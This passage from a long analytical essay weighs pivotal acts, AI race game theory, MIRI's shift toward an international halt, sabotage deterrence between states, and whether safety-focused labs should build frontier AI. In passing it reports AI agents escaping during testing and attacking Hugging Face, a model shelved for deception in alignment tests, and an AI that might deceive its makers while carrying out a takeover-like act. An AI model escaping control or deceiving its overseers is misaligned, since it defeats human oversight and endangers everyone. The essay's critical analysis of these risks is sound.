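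Christiano's comparison with politics is harder to answer, because he shares much of the pessimism about institutions. He thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond to a recognised AI risk in a "totally unproductive way", and he says the Covid-19 pandemic further lowered his confidence in humanity's response. Yet he thought the chance that governments would restrict powerful computers through ordinary policy was much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's total chance of survival. If so, a pivotal act could not be more likely to save humanity by Yudkowsky's own numbers, because its chance of doing so cannot exceed that total. Christiano added that preferring the act would take extreme confidence about how governments work, and he did not think Yudkowsky knew enough to justify it. A group strong enough to impose such a restriction could also impose anything else it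 liked, and he expected governments to treat such a group as a threat to their existence.

### How much time would it buy?

Even a successful act might gain less time than its supporters hope. Thomas Cederborg argued in October 2024 that if an AI permanently shut down every unauthorised project, the people in charge of the AI might still feel pressure from their own side to launch a superintelligence soon, and might have little time to decide what goals to give it. In one of his scenarios, they overlook a flaw in those goals, and humanity contentedly dies out over a few dozen generations.

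One critic replied that an act that does not provide ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky counts the fifty uploaded researchers as pivotal although their work need not slow anyone else down, and Cederborg changed his title to avoid the term. However people use the word, a six-year delay only postpones the catastrophe unless a group has a plan it can complete in that time.

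### Why MIRI turned to an international halt

MIRI has reversed its strategy more than once. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. A research effort it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, in Soares's words. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

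MIRI turned to politics in 2023. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explains that, until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to prevent others from building AGI, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. It changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because its attempts to talk to the public had gone better than it expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

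MIRI described policy work as "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that the organization had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced research.

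A halt would give people time to solve alignment, as MIRI once intended a pivotal act to do. Yudkowsky and Soares also kept a version of the idea of the fifty researchers. They now think that humans at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds, and leave the problem to their smarter successors.

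Barnett and Scher's 2025 agenda compares the halt they prefer, which they call Off Switch and Halt, with three other futures. The "off switch" is the means of stopping AI that governments would build in advance. In the US National Project, the United States seeks control of AI everywhere, which makes it the closest of the four to a pivotal act. Light-Touch continues today's limited regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, states keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects, which works only if they can see what their rivals are doing.

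| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt looks best partly because these ratings leave out how hard it would be to get onto each path. Barnett and Scher also admit that a halt is "not a complete strategy". It might have to last for decades, and someone would still need to work out how to develop AI safely before it ended. Cederborg's question about what people would do with the time applies here too, although a halt would leave more of them free to work on the answer.

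Lisa Thiergart, then a researcher at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She thought MIRI could contribute more through technical work to support safety standards, and did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years. A treaty is more likely if technical experts think a halt would be better than trying hard to solve alignment, but according to another comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, other researchers were arguing the technical details more effectively than MIRI.

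MIRI's change of mind supports only a weak version of the inadequacy premise. Part of it came from despair about alignment, which made a treaty look better by comparison without making governments any more competent. The rest came from evidence that the public and policymakers responded more reasonably than people who had thought for years about institutional failure expected. This shows that some of the best-informed pessimists had been too sure about how people would respond, but not that institutions will act in time, since public interest is a long way from a treaty. A group that had carried out a pivotal act based on the pessimists' 2021 estimate would have had no chance to revise it.

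## What does planning a pivotal act do to everyone else's behaviour?

A group that plans a pivotal act may never get to carry it out, but other people can react to the plan for years beforehand. Critch argued in 2022 that their reactions might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it altogether. He was considering an institution that plans to build AGI and use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counted as force any violation, or threatened violation, of other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody got hurt.

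### Harm before the act

Critch argues that a project planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then become less willing to work with the project or support it. Distrust also grows inside the team as it expands, because its members know one another less well and a newcomer who doubts the plan may look like somebody about to betray it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that developers who would violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer, so a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them was about to leave with a thumb drive and turn the AI against the company.

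If the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down. Rivals who hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees, have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. They could also lose any say over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas for making AI safe. These fears lead them to hurry and take more risks.

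Critch offered all this as prediction. He had no example of a company with such a plan, and said that none of the successful laboratories seemed to favour one, although he had met at least a dozen people who seriously did. His account of growing distrust is plausible for a company with hundreds of staff, but less so for a group of ten close friends. Rivals would also have little fear of a group they thought could not succeed.

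One reader replied that a team's original intention hardly matters, because once it had an aligned AI, it would ask the AI what to do, and the AI would talk the team out of a bad act or into a good one. This doesn't address the harm that comes earlier, when nobody has such an AI. But it does raise a problem for Critch, because if any company with a powerful enough AI might decide to shut down the rest, companies have reason to fear whichever rival is ahead, and a promise never to attempt a pivotal act would reassure them only a little.

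### Who has to stop the other projects?

Critch had heard much the same argument as Yudkowsky's from dozens of people. They concluded that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy every other project's hardware. Critch agrees that letting the other projects continue would be unsafe, but it does not follow that the first group has to stop them, because somebody else could.

A company will probably develop AI with other surprising abilities well before it has AGI. Critch suggests showing these abilities to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and who could then help bring in regulation. Events since then partly support him. The escapes of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got the European Commission's attention, though few binding limits have followed. A supporter of pivotal acts can therefore defend the argument by adding that outsiders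 will not act in time, but this restates the inadequacy premise.

Critch thinks humanity should develop emergency ways to disable hardware quickly, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country develops AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use these powers themselves, because the plan frightens their rivals and because an AI that carried out such an attack might be deceiving its makers. Yudkowsky thought that governments would never prepare such powers. Even if they did, having governments rather than developers hold them would ease fears more within a country than between countries. People may accept that their own government can shut down a runaway project, but a foreign government may see the same equipment as a weapon.

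### Could many institutions do it together?

Critch still thinks humanity needs to change course. He proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about a change as large as a pivotal act would, but in separate steps. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. The process would not require anyone to recruit a team prepared to attack everyone else. Critch argues that it is safer and more practical to attempt than a pivotal act, but does not predict that it will succeed.

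Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the devices would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague", he said, and nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was gentler until Critch made it more specific.

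Other readers raised more problems with the details. An imprecise detector would shut down ordinary computers if it reacted quickly and miss the rogue AI if it reacted slowly. A precise detector would probably need constant updates, and each update would give a hostile AI another way in. Another reader asked what would happen if a system based in the United States found its target in China or Russia.

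Critch presented the immune system as a placeholder that needed much more work, so these faults do not rule out every pivotal process. Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness also applies to him, because he has never said which act he has in mind. But he is right that spreading the work among many institutions does not remove the coercion. Even a treaty on AI chips would need inspectors and some way of dealing with countries that refused them. The advantage of a process is in how others react to it. A government that helps design the inspections and can inspect its rivals has less reason to race than one that expects somebody else's AI to disable its computers without warning.

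Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the discussion of processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to study the options openly beforehand. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, adding institutions and approvals could make an AI project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but slow it so much that a careless rival caused one first.

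Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thought the concept of a pivotal act did harm by pushing people towards heroism. He thought it replaced a messy problem with the tidy one of finding a single decisive act, which he suspected was even harder. It also led people to overlook changes that fall short of the definition, such as a process that each year persuaded a fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously. Kulveit granted that heroism sometimes works, and that armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room. But he argued that most of the safety of a complex system comes from things other than heroism.

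Bensinger answered that a general distrust of heroism doesn't help anyone recognise an exception. AGI would be a new kind of event, so we can't predict how it will behave from the rarity of heroes in history. This is true, but a general rule can still be evidence, and people who think their own case is exceptional should have to explain why. Bensinger's explanation was that AGI will be so powerful, and will arrive so suddenly, that gradual improvements cannot keep up. Kulveit expected smoother change, and the two disagreed much more about how AI would develop than about heroism. Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2% to 5%, and Bensinger gave the same range for pivotal processes.

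### How a race makes developers careless

Game theory can examine Critch's claim that frightened rivals take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

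Suppose two teams with enmity 1 each start at a care level of 0.8. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's. If one team cuts its care by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, because that is the chance that its AI is safe, so it gains 0.008. But the cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Since the gain is larger, the team cuts its care. The other team reasons the same way, and they keep cutting until care falls to 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

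With *n* teams, care settles at 1/(*ne*), or at 1 if that is lower.

| Enmity | Care with two teams | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 73% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 80% |

The figures depend on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If ability ranged from 0 to 2 instead, ability would matter more than care, and even two bitter enemies would take full care. The direction of the effect supports Critch, because a rival that plans to end everyone else's work is worse to lose to. How much worse depends on what the losers expect to happen afterwards. They might not mind losing to a group they trusted to stop the race and otherwise leave them alone.

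A forum post, *Claim*, uses a two-player game to argue that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race. Two equally capable projects each decide whether to speed up. Catastrophe scores −1 for both, and the present situation scores 0. For illustration, suppose a project that speeds up has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safe AI is worth 0.8 to the project that builds it and 0.2 to the other.

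| What happens | Average result for one project |
|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 0 |
| It speeds up alone | −0.10 |
| Its rival speeds up alone | −0.40 |
| Both speed up, and the winner controls all later development | −0.25 |
| Both speed up, and both finish their AI | about −0.63 |

Neither project wants to start a race. But if the winner will control all later development, a project that expects its rival to speed up does better by joining in (−0.25) than by holding back (−0.40). Joining adds no danger, because only the winner's AI is ever finished, and it gives the project an even chance of winning. If both projects would finish their AIs, joining would add a second chance of catastrophe, and holding back would be better even if the rival sped up.

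The same numbers also support the strongest argument for a pivotal act. If both projects are going to race regardless, letting the winner stop the loser reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. Planning a pivotal act can therefore make an existing race less deadly, but it can also make a new race more likely. Whether it helps depends on how far the race has gone and whether the rivals could still agree to stop.

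### When rivals hold back

In both of these models each side chooses once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that do this and can change speed at any time. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, restraint is the only equilibrium. Faster progress in safety and more patience about profits also favour restraint.

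*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler game with the same three ranges. Against a careful rival, a developer that is always careful earns 59 points, and one that always cuts corners earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Mutual care is therefore stable only if the maximum risk of disaster is above about 52%, and careless racing remains stable until that risk reaches about 92%. These thresholds depend on the game's chosen payoffs, but they show how a large prize can lead a self-interested developer to accept a very high risk of disaster.

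Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can hold back now because they fear setting off a race later. A pivotal act would remove that fear, because a firm that could shut down its rival for good would not need to worry about the rival's response. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities for a time, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite in their model, where knowing a rival's ability raises the risk for two teams at enmity 1 from 50% to 67%. In that model, a team that sees a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead, and nobody can use the information to enforce an agreement.

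Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advocated slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Companies give up little by publicly supporting a slowdown until they actually have to slow down. But they would find it harder to offer that support if each believed that another was preparing to shut it down by force.

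### How would rival states respond?

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to stop it as well as race it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They reason that if a state keeps control of its superintelligence, it can impose its will on everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI endangers them all. Either way, rivals have a motive to disrupt the project before it is finished. A capable state could probably do so, because modern AI development depends on enormous facilities and fragile supply chains.

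They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists in rough form. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside the data centres. They want states to deter activities such as a fully automated cycle in which AI systems design their own successors.

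Suppose a private American company planned a pivotal act in which it would use its AI to shut down every other AI project, including Chinese ones. Beijing would have little reason to care that the company meant well or lacked Washington's approval. Beijing might retaliate against the United States as a whole, and Americans who had never heard of the plan would share the consequences.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, point out that a state loses the same thing whether it stops its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. They also worry that bad intelligence could lead to attacks on projects that posed no immediate threat. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that an AI might improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question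 whether a lead of a few months would give one state a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states may not be able to see how far their rivals have got.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that in most forecasts self-improving AI takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. They add that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that the threat of sabotage might steer it towards less dangerous methods, which is a more modest claim than that the threat would stop it. They also argue that a race to superintelligence risks mistaken attacks with or without their doctrine. This is partly fair, since states would fear a rival's AI anyway. But they want governments to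 become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence, which might also make governments attack sooner on poor evidence.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect mistakes. A state cannot count AI systems as it counts planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Cyberattacks alone might not be able to stop a rival's project, in which case a government would have to choose between letting the project continue and openly attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed state. Rendall and colleagues also quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that officials who see defeat as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI. Two such governments would closely resemble the high-enmity teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

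Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the idea that racing is a state's best choice whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In a paper with Matthew Rendall, they think states could at least share what they learn about alignment, because no government benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries were still enemies, but the United States was safer if Soviet weapons were harder to misuse.

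## Should people who fear the technology build it first?

As far as anyone knows, no group has attempted a pivotal act. A milder version of the argument has had far more influence: since nobody is going to stop AI, careful people should lead its development. This argument helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now leading the field.

### What the founders hoped for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg said the next year that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hassabis has since said he imagined scientists taking the last steps towards AGI together in a project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but such a plan works only if nobody else is racing to build AGI.

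OpenAI's founders did not want Google to lead AI development alone. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. Another of his emails, indexed by Tech Emails, describes the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment".

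The plan also included safeguards. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This directly addressed the worry that a new laboratory only adds a competitor, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival met those conditions.

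Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he came to believe that the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do. A careful company could therefore reduce the danger from everyone's AI, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He judges success by whether the total risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

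### How leading is supposed to help

A careful leader could help by setting norms that other companies follow. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Even CA23, a critic of the company, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. The British government was asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

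A leading company can also weaken a norm. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would find it harder to hold the company to this than to a published pledge, because they cannot check what its leaders believe.

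The second hope is that safety researchers learn more from the strongest models. According to an outsider's summary in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, Anthropic plans to build roughly human-level AI and use it to work out how to align more powerful systems. Success would require methods that work on a superintelligence and that researchers could not have developed on weaker models. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

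The same summary lists "a seat at the table" when governments make policy. The test is whether laws turn out stricter or better than they would have without the company. Amodei counts Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California safety law, among its achievements, but its draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, was poorly received. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put months-old proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that lawmakers treat a draft as what a company is asking for.

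In November, Amodei proposed more demanding legislation, including independent evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. So Anthropic does use its influence to ask for limits on itself. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slower pace is winning the race, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Rules that keep companies in their current positions would benefit the leader even if its fears are sincere.

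The last mechanism is to build a lead and then use it for safety work. CA23 argues that this is Anthropic's real strategy: to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause for alignment research, and then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a pivotal act. This is a critic's reading of the company's behaviour, and it conflicts with Amodei's own description. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, far short of the several months in the AI2040 roadmap.

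### Have the companies held back?

Anthropic showed restraint most clearly with its Mythos models, which were unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said hurt the company commercially. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September, Anthropic also limited a less-protected version of Mythos 5.1 to a few American organisations, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

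Anthropic gave something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence than a promise. But the delay also served Anthropic's interests, because a wave of crime committed with Mythos would have hurt the company too. The advantage didn't last. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A lead of a few months helps against hackers because people can use the time to repair software, but it helps much less against an AI that nobody knows how to align.

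OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people gave it. This case bears more directly on extinction risk than the Mythos delay, because OpenAI was worried about what the model itself might do, not just its users. It also shows that a company in a fierce race will sometimes cancel a product, though the interruption was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Transformer ran a headline praising the decision to scrap the model but objecting that it should not have been OpenAI's to make.

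Holding back a release does not stop development. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for four months before the public did, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped during testing. A company could follow a strict release policy and still lose control of a model it never meant to sell. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that this could happen without the public finding out.

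### Did each new laboratory speed up the race?

According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance. But he said that its creation and Anthropic's later split from it had unintentionally sped up the race. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he has fought OpenAI in court and owns a competitor, xAI. Amodei, however, also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

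The release of ChatGPT shows how one company can end its competitors' caution. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. Google had also kept its chatbot from the public. OpenAI, whose founders started it because they wanted someone more trustworthy than Google to lead AI development, released ChatGPT that November. By the following March, both Google and Anthropic had released competing products.

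None of this proves that AI would be less advanced if OpenAI's founders had abstained. Google's researchers had already published the design behind today's language models, and investors might have funded the same scientists elsewhere. The people who left to start Anthropic might have made OpenAI more careful if they had stayed, or they might have helped it go faster. Amodei says that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", but his own test compares the world with Anthropic to one in which it never existed, and the track record covers only the first. Critics who say that Anthropic made things worse have the same problem. People can check smaller claims, such as whether a rival copied a safeguard or how quickly it caught up after a delay, but no one can combine these into the overall comparison that Amodei's test requires.

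### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The usual defence of building first is that abstaining would leave the field to less careful people. This is a good argument if the newcomer takes the place of a less careful developer, but much weaker if the newcomer joins the existing developers without replacing any of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that two companies will each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. A third, more careful company, with a 10% risk, is deciding whether to build one too.

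| What the careful company does | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 36% |
| Joins the other two | about 42% |
| Takes the place of one of them | 28% |
| Joins, and its example cuts the others' risk to 15% each | about 35% |

A company twice as careful as its rivals still increases the total risk by joining them, unless it also makes them safer. If two rivals each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the new company has a 10% chance, its example would have to cut each rival's risk to just under 16% to keep the total risk the same. This is why so much of Anthropic's case rests on its influence over other companies.

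The case for a newcomer entering the race is stronger if only the first superintelligence matters, perhaps because its owner can defend everyone against the rest. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that is carelessly built or in the wrong hands. Suppose the existing developers would cause a disaster 40% of the time and the newcomer 20% of the time, and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Entering then lowers the overall risk from 40% to 35%. But the benefit disappears if the extra competition raises the other developers' risk to about 47%. Extra competitors raised the risk by more than that in Armstrong and colleagues' model of bitterly opposed teams.

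The defence also depends on the newcomer being right that it is more careful than its rivals, which every founder can claim. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that he and his colleagues shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but he also objected to an arrangement that might let Musk become a dictator. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. At most one of these groups could have been the safest, yet each had reason to build if it trusted its own judgement. The unilateralist's curse describes this pattern more formally.

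Governments reason the same way. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, nine years after Altman used the same comparison. Rendall and colleagues object that only one country can win such a race, and that country might not be the United States.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), adds a moral condition in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he has no confident answer to whether it is right for people to build a technology that threatens everyone if they expect to do it more safely than their competitors. He is confident, though, that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". On this view, a company that says it is in a race it did not choose should not only build carefully but also try as hard as it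 can to end the race. Amodei has called for governments to control the pace of AI, but he considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

### Should safety-minded employees leave?

The people who build these systems disagreed publicly about this question in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). They wanted help slowing the industry down, but signing did not commit them to leaving it.

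Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, after three years there and at OpenAI working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity. In his resignation post, reproduced in full in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He said many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there was no better path. He also thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements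 between American companies more likely.

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon's post drew enormous attention, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives added to it. Some of his former colleagues agreed with his account of the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). He therefore broadly agreed with Coxon about the risk but disagreed with him about whether to stay.

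Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, describes safety researchers who feel their companies are in a trap, where stopping would let less conscientious people take over and continuing might make the researchers party to enormous harm. Benton instead joined METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. He thinks there will not be enough political will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how advanced it is.

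In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio*). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects each American company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, and the claim that the United States must build it before China, on the grounds that none of the companies is ready to build AI safely. Bengio is still trying to build AI himself through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to make AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders and does not need to sell the most capable model,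 but Bengio too is asking talented people to trust that his group can build AI more safely than the others.

Amodei's main reply was the list of nine decisions, which he posted in October in answer to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He said that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's criticism better. Soares was unimpressed by how Amodei handled Coxon's warning. He writes that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead argued that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied. The criticism grew before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, raising more than $81 billion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a statement against the company's risk-taking, published the day before the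 sale, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures.

Whether one employee should leave depends partly on the job. If a careful safety researcher quits and the company hires somebody less careful, its models may become more dangerous, so "someone worse will" can be a fair reason to stay. It is a poorer reason for someone like Coxon, whose work made the models more capable, because a weaker replacement would slow the company down. Either way, one departure changes little, and a company that loses many people may fall behind its rivals. Benton would rather see the companies hold back together, but he notes that agreeing to do so now could expose them to antitrust claims. They would need legal protection from the government, which people who argue for building first assume will not act in time.

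## Does keeping development secret make it safer?

A company that builds AI because it distrusts everyone else also has to decide how much to tell them. It might withhold research that could help others build dangerous systems. It might protect a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) from theft. Or it might hide what its systems can do from the public and lawmakers. A company can describe any of these policies as security, but a good reason for one often doesn't justify another.

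Guarding the weights is the easiest form of secrecy to defend. Someone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. But a company can protect the weights and still be open about the model's abilities. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, for example, it told the public how good the model was at hacking.

Withholding research is harder to judge, because the same idea may help make AI both safer and more powerful. Hiding a system's abilities is the hardest to justify, because the people left uninformed include those who could object or intervene.

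### MIRI's private research

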